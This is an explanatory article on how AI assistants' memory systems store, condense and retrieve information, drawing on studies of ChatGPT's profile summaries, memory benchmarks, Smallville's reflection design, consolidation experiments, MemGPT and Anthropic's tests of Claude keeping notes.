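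The 2026 version added a page where users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it. OpenAI warns on its help page that this summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or drawn from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. According to Khemani, a model writes the page by summarising the underlying profile, which is itself a model's summary of the conversations. ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer, but OpenAI says the list may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

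So memory may still affect a hotel booking even if the page doesn't mention hotels. The page is more useful for spotting a wrong statement than for ruling out an influence. The traveller's page might read "You travel for work and look for good value", which fits both profile A and profile B, so he couldn't tell which hotel to expect.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* adds that people can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, but that a wrong assumption by the system is harder to notice. A missing condition may be even harder to notice, because the remaining sentence looks familiar.

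Some users had relied on saved memories for exact instructions. In the OpenAI forum post *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune argues that an automatic summary can't preserve exceptions and priorities as reliably as notes the user controls. Another user in the thread fears that detailed notes on stock, prices and clients would shrink to "the user works in jewelry". Mark G. replied that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. OpenAI now labels saved memories "legacy" on its help page, but some users can still switch back to them. People with complaints are more likely to post, so the thread is poor evidence of how common the losses are.

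### How often extraction and updating fail

Dash and colleagues also checked whether saved memories matched what users had said by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each memory with the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is probably true, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend.

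Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see, so the 4% could be too high. The researchers also give a figure of 84% for memories grounded in the user's text. This test is weaker because it measures the share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the history, and a sentence can reuse a user's words while changing their meaning. Neither figure covers facts that ChatGPT should have saved and didn't.

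Chen and colleagues also measured omissions. They created 20 fictional users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, and generated conversations averaging about 160,000 tokens per user, with 14,948 labelled facts in total. They tested six memory systems that developers can add to an assistant, comparing what each had stored after every session with what it should have stored. Most of these systems keep separate records instead of one continuous summary, but they extract and update statements in much the same way.

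| System | Facts extracted | Stored statements that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
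| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

Five of the six systems missed more than half of the updates. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to extraction, because a system that never stored the old fact has nothing to update. The rate of wrong updates was about 1% or less, but only because the systems attempted so few updates. Almost a tenth of the updates Memobase made were wrong.

Some errors came from the assistant's own statements. The researchers had it mention false details, such as the wrong name for a user's friend, which the user neither confirmed nor corrected. MemOS stored 55% of these details. Memobase stored 19%, but it also stored little of what the user said. The 2025 ChatGPT profile may have avoided some of these errors by including only the user's side of recent conversations.

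The researchers then added irrelevant conversations until each user's history reached about a million tokens. Mem0 extracted only 3.2% of the facts from these longer histories. MemOS extracted 81.9%, more than it had from the shorter ones, but the share of its stored statements that were accurate fell from 59.6% to 43.8%.

The test has some weaknesses. GPT-4o judged the results, although human reviewers rated 95.7% of a large sample of the labels correct. The researchers looked for each update among the ten most relevant stored records, so some updates counted as missed may have been stored but ranked lower. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system with the best results. The test did not include ChatGPT or Claude, so its results can't be used as error rates for either.

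Newer methods do much better. On the version of the test with shorter histories, Kang and colleagues report that MemReader made 94.55% of updates correctly and missed 5.12%. At that rate, MemReader would still miss about one change for a user whose circumstances changed 20 times. MemReader also comes from MemTensor, but the improvement is so large that many of the earlier omissions probably came from poor extraction rather than being an unavoidable result of condensing conversations.

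## What happens when the assistant draws general conclusions from its records?

A user profile mostly summarizes what the user said. Reflection goes further, because the model saves its own general conclusions as new records.

### The memory stream

The design comes from a simulation in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which populated a game town called Smallville with 25 characters, or agents, run by an early ChatGPT model. Each agent started with a paragraph of background. For two days of game time, the agents planned their days, went to work and talked to each other, while the software kept a list, called the memory stream, of whatever they perceived or did. Each record holds a sentence, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries", and the times the record was created and last retrieved.

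The stream soon outgrew the context window, and summarising all of it gave dull results. When the model had only a summary of everything Isabella had done, it answered a question about her passions with remarks about cleanliness and organisation in the cafe. Park and colleagues therefore had the software score every record and supply the best ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the record was last retrieved, so it halves in just under six game days. The model rates each record's importance from 1 to 10 when the software creates the record, for example 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush on a date. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. The software rescales each of the three so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then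 adds them with equal weights.

This score is harder to predict than similarity alone. The importance rating depends on a model's judgement. Recency depends on earlier requests, because retrieving a record makes it count as recent again, so asking one question can change what the next one retrieves. Rescaling also means that a new record with an unusually high or low value can reorder the others, because it widens the range against which they are all scaled. In plain similarity search, a new record can push others down the list but can't change their order relative to each other.

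### How the agents reflect

Park and colleagues added reflection because agents with only raw observations generalised poorly. When Klaus, a simulated student, was asked to choose someone to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a neighbour he passed often but hardly knew. With reflections, he picked Maria, because his memory now included the conclusion that they both cared about research.

Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. At an average rating of 3, that takes about 50 events. The software then shows the model the 100 latest records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions that can be answered from them, such as what topic Klaus Mueller is passionate about. The software searches the records with each question and gives the model the results. The model writes five insights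 and lists the records that support each one. The software saves each insight, such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification", with pointers to its supporting records.

The search also covers earlier reflections, so the model can draw new conclusions from old ones. Over time this produces trees, with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them.

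### What reflection added, and the errors

Park and colleagues tested the design by interviewing the agents after the two days. They then asked 100 people to watch a replay of one agent's life and rank five answers to each interview question by believability. Four answers came from versions of the system and one from a human playing the agent. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings, with higher ratings for more believable answers.

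| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No memory of any kind | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. One question was what Maria would give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without reflections, she replied that she didn't know what he liked, even though they had talked many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

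A confident wrong answer can look believable, so believability does not establish accuracy. All versions also drew on the history that the full system had produced. Park and colleagues chose not to rerun the town for each version because the runs would have diverged into different states. Sharing one history made the comparison cleaner but left open how an agent without reflection would have behaved over the two days.

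Some errors came from retrieval. Tom remembered that he planned to discuss the election at Isabella's Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure there was a party. Other errors were embellishments. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail the model must have picked up in training. Inventions were rarer. When the researchers asked agents whom they knew, 6 of 453 answers were made up.

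The error most like a faulty reflection involved Isabella's interests. Other agents suggested ideas for her party, such as a Shakespearean reading, and she rarely refused. Later she described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect this came from the training that makes chat models polite and cooperative, so the error may be partly due to the model. The memory design probably made the error persist, because each agreement became a record that could shape later answers.

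### How "book the cheapest hotel" becomes "is frugal"

The traveller's five remarks would not add up to an importance of 150, so suppose the booking assistant reflects at a lower threshold. From the session 1 remark, "I'm paying for Leeds myself, so book the cheapest hotel", the model infers that the traveller is frugal. This conclusion leaves out the condition that the traveller is paying. A profile can leave this out too, but the line "Prefers the cheapest hotels" is still about hotels, whereas "is frugal" could affect anything with a price.

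*MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems, counts overgeneralizing as an error. Its instructions to the grading model give the example of a system that stores a liking for sushi as a liking for Asian food. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that condensing records can remove the details needed to decide whether a lesson still applies. Han and colleagues warn that condensing records can also erase where a statement came from, how certain it was and which versions conflicted.

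The next reflection can build on the first. A model might combine "is frugal" with "the 6.30 flight was fine this once" and conclude that the traveller accepts early flights to save money. He never said so, and the conclusion contradicts his rule about flights before 8 am. If the assistant later retrieves both conclusions, they look like two pieces of evidence for thrift, although both rest on one remark about a trip to Leeds.

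The conclusion then competes with the remark it came from. Suppose the sessions were a week apart, the model reflected just after the last one, and the traveller asks for the Leeds hotel two days later. With invented but plausible importance ratings and similarities, the Smallville score ranks the records like this:

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The traveller is frugal" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
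| Move to Bristol | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Hotels near the client's office | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.40 |
| Cheapest hotel in Leeds | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| No flights before 8 am | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 6.30 flight accepted once | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The assistant last accessed the remark about client visits, for example, 552 hours ago, which gives it a raw recency of 0.063. Raw recency across the store runs from 0.027 to 0.786, so the remark's recency rescales to 0.05. Its importance rating of 5, on a range from 2 to 7, becomes 0.60, and its similarity of 0.70, on a range from 0.40 to 0.80, becomes 0.75. The three rescaled scores add up to 1.40.

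If the software returned only two records, the model would receive the facts that the traveller is frugal and lives in Bristol, but neither remark about hotels. Those two remarks would have come first if the records were ranked by similarity alone. Retrieval also makes "is frugal" count as recent again, which gives it an advantage the next time.

A developer forecasting the Leeds booking would have to guess when the assistant last reflected, which questions the model generated, how it worded the conclusions and which other records it had retrieved since. Once the reflection exists, the developer can read it and, in Park and colleagues' design, follow its pointers back to the evidence. But if a user deletes the session 1 remark, its influence may remain unless the software also follows those pointers and deletes the conclusion.

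### How often the history supports what a model writes

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 records that two memory systems had written from long conversations. They checked each record first against the passages the system had cited for it, then against the results of a wider search of the earlier conversation. The wider search found support for nearly 60% of the records that had looked unsupported, so pointers like those in Smallville can be incomplete even when the conclusion is sound. Still, 17% to 21% of all the records remained unsupported.

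The individual facts can often be right while the combination is wrong. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job and the connection between them. A writer can also change when something happened or record a plan as a completed event, as when Khemani's profile included a trip to Turkey that he never took.

Having a second model check records before they are saved is a poor safeguard. When Liu and Zhao tested three open models on this task, the models accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported records, depending on the model and the method. A false connection could be harder to reject when the statement also contains several plausible facts. Many of the 400 records were ordinary extracted facts, so the rates don't apply directly to reflections. But reflections combine more material, so they probably carry at least as much risk.

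### The same experiences, rewritten in different ways

Smallville's agents stored reflections alongside the original records. Many later systems instead use consolidation, in which a model rewrites stored records into fewer, more general ones and often discards the originals. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeated consolidation affects an agent's performance.

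Their most controlled tests use grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by keeping the largest object and erasing the rest. The puzzles come from six families, which differ in how the program must select objects. For the tests described here, the researchers supplied correct solutions whenever a model updated the memory, so errors in the memory could not come from failed attempts.

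The researchers began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, had solved without memory. The model either consolidated all the solutions into memory in a single update or updated its memory after each puzzle (streaming). After ten rounds, it solved 18 of the 19 puzzles with the single-update memory and 10 with the streamed one. Over ten repeats, the gap was smaller but still clear, at 70.0% against 55.8%. Both conditions used the same experiences, so the difference came from the update schedule.

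The researchers had picked puzzles the model had already solved, so some of the original successes were probably lucky, and part of the fall from 100% would have happened anyway. The paper also reports the streamed result inconsistently, giving a failure rate of 54% in the abstract and 46% in the main text. A larger test, covering 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory, is a better guide.

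| Memory | Mean accuracy over ten runs | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

After one pass, the average had hardly moved, but the model failed 11 of the puzzles in every run. Chance can't explain this, since a model that solves a puzzle half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of failing it ten times in a row. The other 22 puzzles must have averaged about 83%, well above the original 58.5%. So the first pass made the outcomes more consistent, though the average didn't show it, and a third of the puzzles became consistently wrong.

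On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, streamed memories scored 17 to 38 points below memories built in one pass. Consolidating each type of task separately worked better than consolidating all types together, and streaming mixed batches made the decline faster. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, a memory accumulated over 15 tasks gained overgeneralised entries about five times as fast as fresh memories built for one task at a time, based on a model's ratings of the entries.

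### How lessons lose their conditions

In another household test, GPT-5.4 condensed 768 records of successful attempts into ten general lessons. With these, the open model Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks, compared with 19 without memory. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, then rewrote the memory 200 times as new records arrived, and the number of completed tasks fell to 22.

By then, 21 of the 38 lessons opened with the advice to always light the target object with a desk lamp. That advice is useful for tasks about examining an object under a lamp, which made up 8 of the 48 tasks, but the lessons no longer included that condition. They had also lost the useful tip that the agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it inside the fridge or sink.

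Performance can also drop suddenly. In a similar run, one update merged 50 lessons into a single ten-step procedure, and the number of tasks Qwen3.5-27B completed fell from 37 to 24. A developer who had checked the memory one update earlier would have had no warning.

The weak writer explains some of this, but GPT-5.4 made comparable mistakes on the puzzles. In one run, after ten passes through the 19 puzzles, its memory held a single lesson, which was to find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. Zhang and colleagues then set a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved all ten test grids without memory, but when given the memory it followed the lesson and failed on all ten.

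Part of this harm arises when the model uses its stored memories. With a badly degraded memory, an automatic method for improving prompts raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it selected included an instruction to treat any stored strategy only as a tentative hint. Prompt length was not the main cause of the harm, since padding prompts from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points.

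### Keeping the raw records

As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave the model past solutions instead of lessons drawn from them. Over ten runs on new puzzles from the same families, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory and 76.6% with the raw solutions, which remained useful as more accumulated. With a streamed memory that the model rewrote after every puzzle, it averaged 43.2% at the end.

On the household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory and 91.1% with records of past attempts, each of which a model had summarised separately. With three published consolidation methods, it scored between 57.1% and 75.3%. Condensing one experience at a time therefore seems much safer than merging many. The records did not have this advantage on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 66% with all the records, 68% without memory and 74% with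 one of the consolidation methods.

The researchers varied what an update could do while keeping the puzzles and their order fixed, to find out which part of streaming causes the damage.

| What each update could do | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not reword them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
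| Keep raw solutions and draw no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewording old lessons and seeing them while writing new ones both do harm, since an early mistake can shape later lessons. Even the best streamed version scores lower than the raw solutions, so the model loses some information when it first writes a lesson. The middle three figures have no error ranges, and each puzzle counts for two points, so small differences are weak evidence. Hiding the earlier lessons didn't help when updates covered eight puzzles at a time, and it left the store full of duplicates.

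Rewriting notes can quickly erase new information. *AMBER* (2026) studies agents that use websites and overwrite their notes after each step. Feedback from the website survived in 25.6% of runs after two steps and in 0.8% after five.

### Letting the model choose

Zhang and colleagues also let the model choose whether to keep a raw solution, delete an entry or consolidate several solutions into a lesson. They compared this with forced consolidation, where no raw solution remained after an update.

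| Puzzles per update | Forced consolidation | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 47.8% | 39.8% |
| 32 | 59.0% | 55.4% |

According to the abstract, free choice doubled accuracy, but these ten-run averages show no reliable advantage. Larger batches helped more than free choice did, probably because related puzzles are easier to group when a model processes 32 at once.

The model retained nearly all the benefit of memory when it could read only the raw solutions it had chosen to keep, but did no better than without memory when it could read only the lessons. A version that could keep and delete solutions but never consolidate them matched or beat one that was also free to consolidate them. When coding agents had full control of their own memory, their performance rose and then fell.

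### From puzzles to personal assistants

All these tests use puzzles or simulated environments with answers that software can check. None involves a person whose preferences an assistant has to learn, so applying the results to personal assistants is an inference. The damage may be less for personal assistants because users can correct a wrong conclusion, and an assistant that updates its memory once a day rewrites it less often than one that updates after every task. It could also be greater, since nobody supplies correct answers about a user and a wrong conclusion about someone's character may never produce an obvious failure. Luo and colleagues note that reflection without outside feedback can drift from the facts.

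Evidence from less artificial settings supports the same conclusion. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on the histories of real software projects. For 76 tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory, it examines the failures that occurred with five memory systems. Manual inspection traced 115 failed runs to memory, though this count isn't a failure rate. In some runs, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component, and in others it extended the solution beyond what the task needed. These mistakes resemble booking a cheap hotel for a trip the firm is paying for.

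### Why draw conclusions at all

Raw records grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping everything won't work in the long term, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, recommends consolidating selected experiences rather than keeping them all verbatim. Long prompts take more compute to process even when they do little harm to accuracy. *PACIFIC* (2026), a study of how personality relates to preferences, found that accuracy fell from 61.75% to 59.5% when the number of preferences in the prompt rose from 5 to 25. It proposes storing personality traits as a compact substitute. The drop is small, though, and the substitute would replace detailed preferences with traits such as "is frugal".

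The stronger argument is that general lessons apply to new cases. The traveller never mentioned hire cars, so a search for "hire car" might not find his old message about a Leeds hotel. The conclusion "chooses the cheapest option when he pays himself" would help an assistant book him a car for a holiday. The household test supports this argument, since ten lessons written in one pass more than doubled the number of tasks completed. A short list of conclusions is also easier for a user to check than hundreds of messages.

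It therefore makes sense to keep the evidence along with the conclusions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends linking every general lesson to the experiences behind it, so that a later check can correct a bad generalisation. In *Hindsight is 20/20*, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) describe a system that stores facts and opinions separately and gives each opinion a confidence score between 0 and 1. When new facts arrive, a model judges whether they support, weaken or contradict the opinion. Support raises the score by a fixed amount, weakening evidence lowers it by the same amount, and a contradiction lowers it by twice that.

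With this system, an open model with 20 billion parameters correctly answered 83.6% of the questions on a test of long conversations, compared with 39.0% when it received the full history. The system also has an elaborate search method, so the gain can't be credited to its opinions alone. Several of the researchers work for Vectorize, a company that develops agent memory. The system's conclusions depend on settings for skepticism, literalism and empathy. In one example, the same facts about remote work lead to a favourable or unfavourable opinion depending on the settings. A developer would need to know those settings as well as the evidence to predict the opinion.

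Scores can mislead as well. In one of the household runs by Zhang and colleagues, the top lesson had 99 votes, but the model had replaced the lesson's content several times and the votes had carried over. A score also can't restore a missing condition. If the traveller keeps booking cheap holidays and staying near clients' offices, confidence in "is frugal" might settle around 0.5, which wouldn't help the assistant choose a hotel in Leeds. The system may also reword an opinion when evidence contradicts it, and adding "when he is paying" would help far more than changing the score.

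## What changes when the model decides what to remember?

With self-managed memory, both the write step and the read step depend on the model's judgement.

### How MemGPT divides the work

Researchers at UC Berkeley introduced the design in *MemGPT*, when context windows were small. The standard version of GPT-4 held about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 140 short messages. MemGPT gives the model three memory areas inside the context window and two outside it.

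| Area | Contents | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions (inside) | A description of the memory areas and of the functions for using them | Nothing |
| Working context (inside) | Notes on the user and the current task | The model |
| Message queue (inside) | Recent messages | The software, which drops or summarises the oldest |
| Recall storage (outside) | The full history of messages | The software adds to it, and the model can search it |
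| Archival storage (outside) | Further notes and documents | The model, which can also search it |

The model acts on memory through function calls, which are pieces of output in a fixed format. The software checks each call, runs it and returns the result, including any error, such as when the model tries to add text to a full window. The model can request another run right after a call, so it can make several calls before it replies. It can search by date, exact text or similarity, and the software returns long results in pages.

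When the message queue is nearly full, the software inserts a warning that it will soon trim old messages and that the model should save anything important. In one example, a user has just said he likes Formula 1 for the speed and adrenaline, and after the warning the model saves a "Key Personality Trait" about enjoying high-speed activities. The software determined when the warning appeared, but the model chose to record a trait instead of the user's words, much as it would in reflection.

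### One remark from arrival to use

Suppose the traveller's booking assistant works this way, and he says in session 2, "for client visits the firm pays, stay near their office".

1. The software adds the remark to the message queue and to recall storage. It then runs the model on the instructions, the working context and the queue.
2. The model judges whether the remark deserves a note. If so, it outputs a call to add a line such as "Client visits: firm pays, stay near the client's office".
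3. The software adds the line to the working context and reports success. The model runs again and replies to the traveller.
4. Over the next weeks, newer messages push the remark out of the queue. The original stays in recall storage and the note stays in the working context.
5. The traveller asks for a hotel for the client meeting in Leeds. The note is already in the context window, so the model can apply it without searching.

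If the model made no note in step 2, the rule can affect the answer only if the model searches recall storage, uses a query that returns the remark, and reads far enough through the results to find it.

A model that controls its own searches can use one result to form the next query. For the traveller, one search might find the firm's rule and another the client's address. The researchers tested this with 140 pairs of random codes, in which looking up one code could return another code to look up. GPT-4 had all the pairs in its context window but scored 0% when the answer was four lookups away. With MemGPT's search functions, the number of lookups did not affect its score.

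The benefit was smaller on ordinary conversation. MemGPT correctly answered 82.4% of questions that referred back to five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 correctly answered 63.0% from a summary of all five sessions, but 79.2% when it had the last session in full and a summary of the others.

### From MemGPT to plain files

Letta, the company that grew out of MemGPT, developed the design further. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese article on agent memory, researchers at Letta and Berkeley also proposed "sleep-time compute", in which the model reorganises its context between requests.

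Many newer agents replace MemGPT's special storage areas with ordinary text files. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, gives Claude Code and the open-source personal agent OpenClaw as examples. The model can open, edit and delete its notes much as it would any other file.

A short index file often takes the place of the working context. 机器之心 reports that Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md at the start of each session. This part is an index to the other notes, which the model has to open itself. Like a user profile, the index is loaded into every session, along with any errors in it. According to Claude Code's documentation, the model follows long instruction files less closely.

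Claude's consumer app has moved in the same direction. According to MemOS, which sells a competing memory system, the app's memory changed on 10 July 2026 from a daily summary to separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. If the traveller mentions a change in the morning and Claude decides to save it, Claude can therefore use it in a conversation that afternoon.

### Three sets of notes from the same five remarks

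A fact can fail to reach the answer because the model never saved it, overwrote it or never looked it up. The traveller's five remarks could plausibly leave an assistant with any of these notes:

| Notes after session 5 | How they could arise | Likely hotel in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Main file: "Client visits: firm pays, stay near client's office. Own trips: cheapest hotel. No flights before 8 am. Lives in Bristol." | The model saved each lasting remark with its condition | Near the client's office |
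| Main file: "Leeds: cheapest hotel. No flights before 8 am. Lives in Bristol." | The model never saved the rule about client visits, or dropped it while rewriting the file after the move | The cheapest |
| Main file: "Lives in Bristol. See travel.md for trips." The client rule is in travel.md | The model moved details out of the main file to keep it short | Near the client's office, if the model opens travel.md |

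Anyone who can read the notes can forecast the booking fairly well if everything is in the main file. If the rule is in travel.md, the outcome also depends on a choice the model has not yet made. A forecaster without access to the notes has to allow for all three cases.

Small chances of failure at each step combine into a larger one. Suppose the model saves such a rule 90% of the time, keeps it through later edits 90% of the time and opens the right file 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the rule reaches the context window about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the model still has to apply it correctly.

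An edit can lose information even when it corrects a mistake. In an example from *MemGPT*, a user says he doesn't like horror films and prefers romantic comedies. The model replaces the note "I watch horror movies" with "I like romantic comedies". The new note is true, but the working context no longer contains anything about horror, so his dislike of it is recorded only in the stored conversation.

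The same research gives clear cases of a model failing to search its conversation history. In one test, the assistant had to greet a returning user with a message that drew on their earlier conversations. When the assistant had its notes, the greeting scored 0.82 for similarity to the known facts about the user. When the researchers removed the notes but left the full conversation history searchable, the score fell to 0.75. The model generally didn't search the history before writing the greeting, so the information had no effect even though all of it was available.

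In a test on Wikipedia documents, the model often stopped paging through search results before it reached the right one. Sometimes it asked the user to narrow the question, which the researchers counted as a failure because no user was there to answer. If a user were booking a hotel, such a question might be the best response.

### What a log of calls can settle

Every operation on the store is an explicit call, so the software can log its time, exact text and result. If the assistant books the cheapest hotel in Leeds, an engineer can use the log to find out which step failed. The model might never have tried to save the rule after session 2, or it might have saved the rule and later removed it in an edit. Both histories leave identical notes, so the engineer couldn't tell them apart from the notes alone. If the rule was in travel.md, the log would also show whether the model opened that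 file.

A background process that rewrites a whole profile usually leaves engineers less information than self-managed memory does, because it can merge dozens of remarks at once without recording which remark led to which line. Similarity search can be logged as fully as self-managed memory, but its logs mostly show scores. The logs for self-managed memory also include the query the model chose.

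The log is useful only if it outlasts the agent's session and the agent can't edit it. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running Claude as an agent, stores the session log outside the program that runs the model, and the log survives a restart, according to i-SCOOP. The service also keeps versions of stored memories, which may help with restoring an earlier state.

Even a complete log is little help in predicting what the model will save. It shows how the model handled the last remark about hotels, but the model may handle the next one differently. The log also may not show why the model left something out, because a model that saves nothing makes no tool call and may not record a reason.

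### Memory in a database test

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) examines what Claude models write down when they can decide for themselves. One experiment used a task from Continual Learning Bench, a set of tests for agents that must learn over time. The agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it receives the correct one and may write a note for later. Every question starts a new session, and only a directory of notes carries over.

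박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, gives the average scores:

| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.655 | 0.644 | 0.564 |
| With memory | 0.838 | 0.833 | about 0.82 |

Each column compares a model with itself, so the gain comes from memory and not from a better model. The scores don't show that letting the model choose was the best design, because they include no comparison with a fixed rule. Saving every question with its correct answer, for example, might have achieved much of the same gain.

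机器之心 reports that the models kept very different notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why it had been wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections when it had been wrong. Opus 5 was the first to turn its mistakes into tested rules. Most of its entries included an explanation of how it knew the rule was right, along with answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls.

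The models also differed in how often they read their notes. Without a reminder, Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering about nine times in ten, and Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and then test its guesses, its score almost doubled. The instruction changed both habits at once, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped.

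Because of these differences, what people have learned about predicting an assistant with self-managed memory may not hold after its model is replaced. Replacing the model changes what the assistant saves and when it checks its memory, even if the instructions and files stay the same. The new model also inherits the older model's notes, which may include untested guesses. By contrast, a new model using verbatim retrieval would still receive the same passages for the same request.

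### A rule that made memory worse

A developer could try to make the store more predictable by telling the model exactly what to save. The researchers tested several such rules one at a time. When told to record only failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory. Anthropic now gives its leading models only the simple guidance to make a note when someone asks or when something is clearly worth remembering.

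机器之心 takes the result to mean that stronger models do better with their own judgement than with rules fixed in advance. That is plausible, but recording only failures is an unusually poor rule for this task because it excludes confirmed answers, which the best notes contained and the model could reuse for later questions. A rule to save every confirmed fact with its source might do better, and would still let a developer predict what the store contains.

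A rule to save only corrections might keep the traveller's exception about the 6.30 flight, but it would lose his instruction about client visits, which he gave before anything had gone wrong. A rule to save any instruction about who pays would cover the Leeds booking, but not other things that turn out to matter next year. The more tightly a developer specifies what to save, the more the result depends on the developer's guess about future requests.

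### Pokémon with 413 files, and with nine

In a longer experiment, Claude models with a folder for notes played *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which players earn badges as they progress. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, and 机器之心 both compare Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, with the much newer Fable 5 after about 10,000 steps. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) also reports the size of the models' notes.

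| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 9, plus a main file |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Characters of text | About 978,000 | About 43,400 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 created a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These records kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort on them. Around step 10,000, it started its fourth set of "main" folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

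Fable 5 mainly saved information the game didn't display. It left out its money and position because they were on the screen every turn. The main file held its current goals, plans for the next big fights and its own rules for using memory. The two folders held routes and tactics. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because Fable 5 is a far better model and would probably have earned more badges than Sonnet 3.7 even with the same notes. A cleaner test would have one model play with each style of note-taking, or have each model play with the other's notes. Still, the 17 steps without a move are direct evidence that keeping notes can interfere with the task.

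Short notes can also be wrong. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 varied the timing of its button presses and caught it at once. It then saved a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. Catching Pokémon involves chance, so one success is weak evidence for the rule.

### Correcting the notes afterwards

A model has to write notes before it is clear what will happen next, and later sessions may rely on a note that was wrong from the start. In the Pokémon game, Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance is a one-way drop back to the earlier route. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark but recorded it on the wrong side of the mountain. It left the building, noted that it had finished crossing Mt. Moon, and soon fell down the drop.

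The fall was evidence of the mistake, but Claude's navigation tool didn't display the drop, so Claude concluded that it had just walked too far west, which fitted its notes. It fell three times, retreated to a town before the mountain and never reached Cerulean City on the other side.

The researchers then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the error. Claude compared its notes with the record of the session, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it crossed the mountain and reached Cerulean City. This is better evidence about memory than the comparison between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, because the two attempts differed mainly in the notes. But it is only one incident, and Claude could correct the note only because the raw record still existed.

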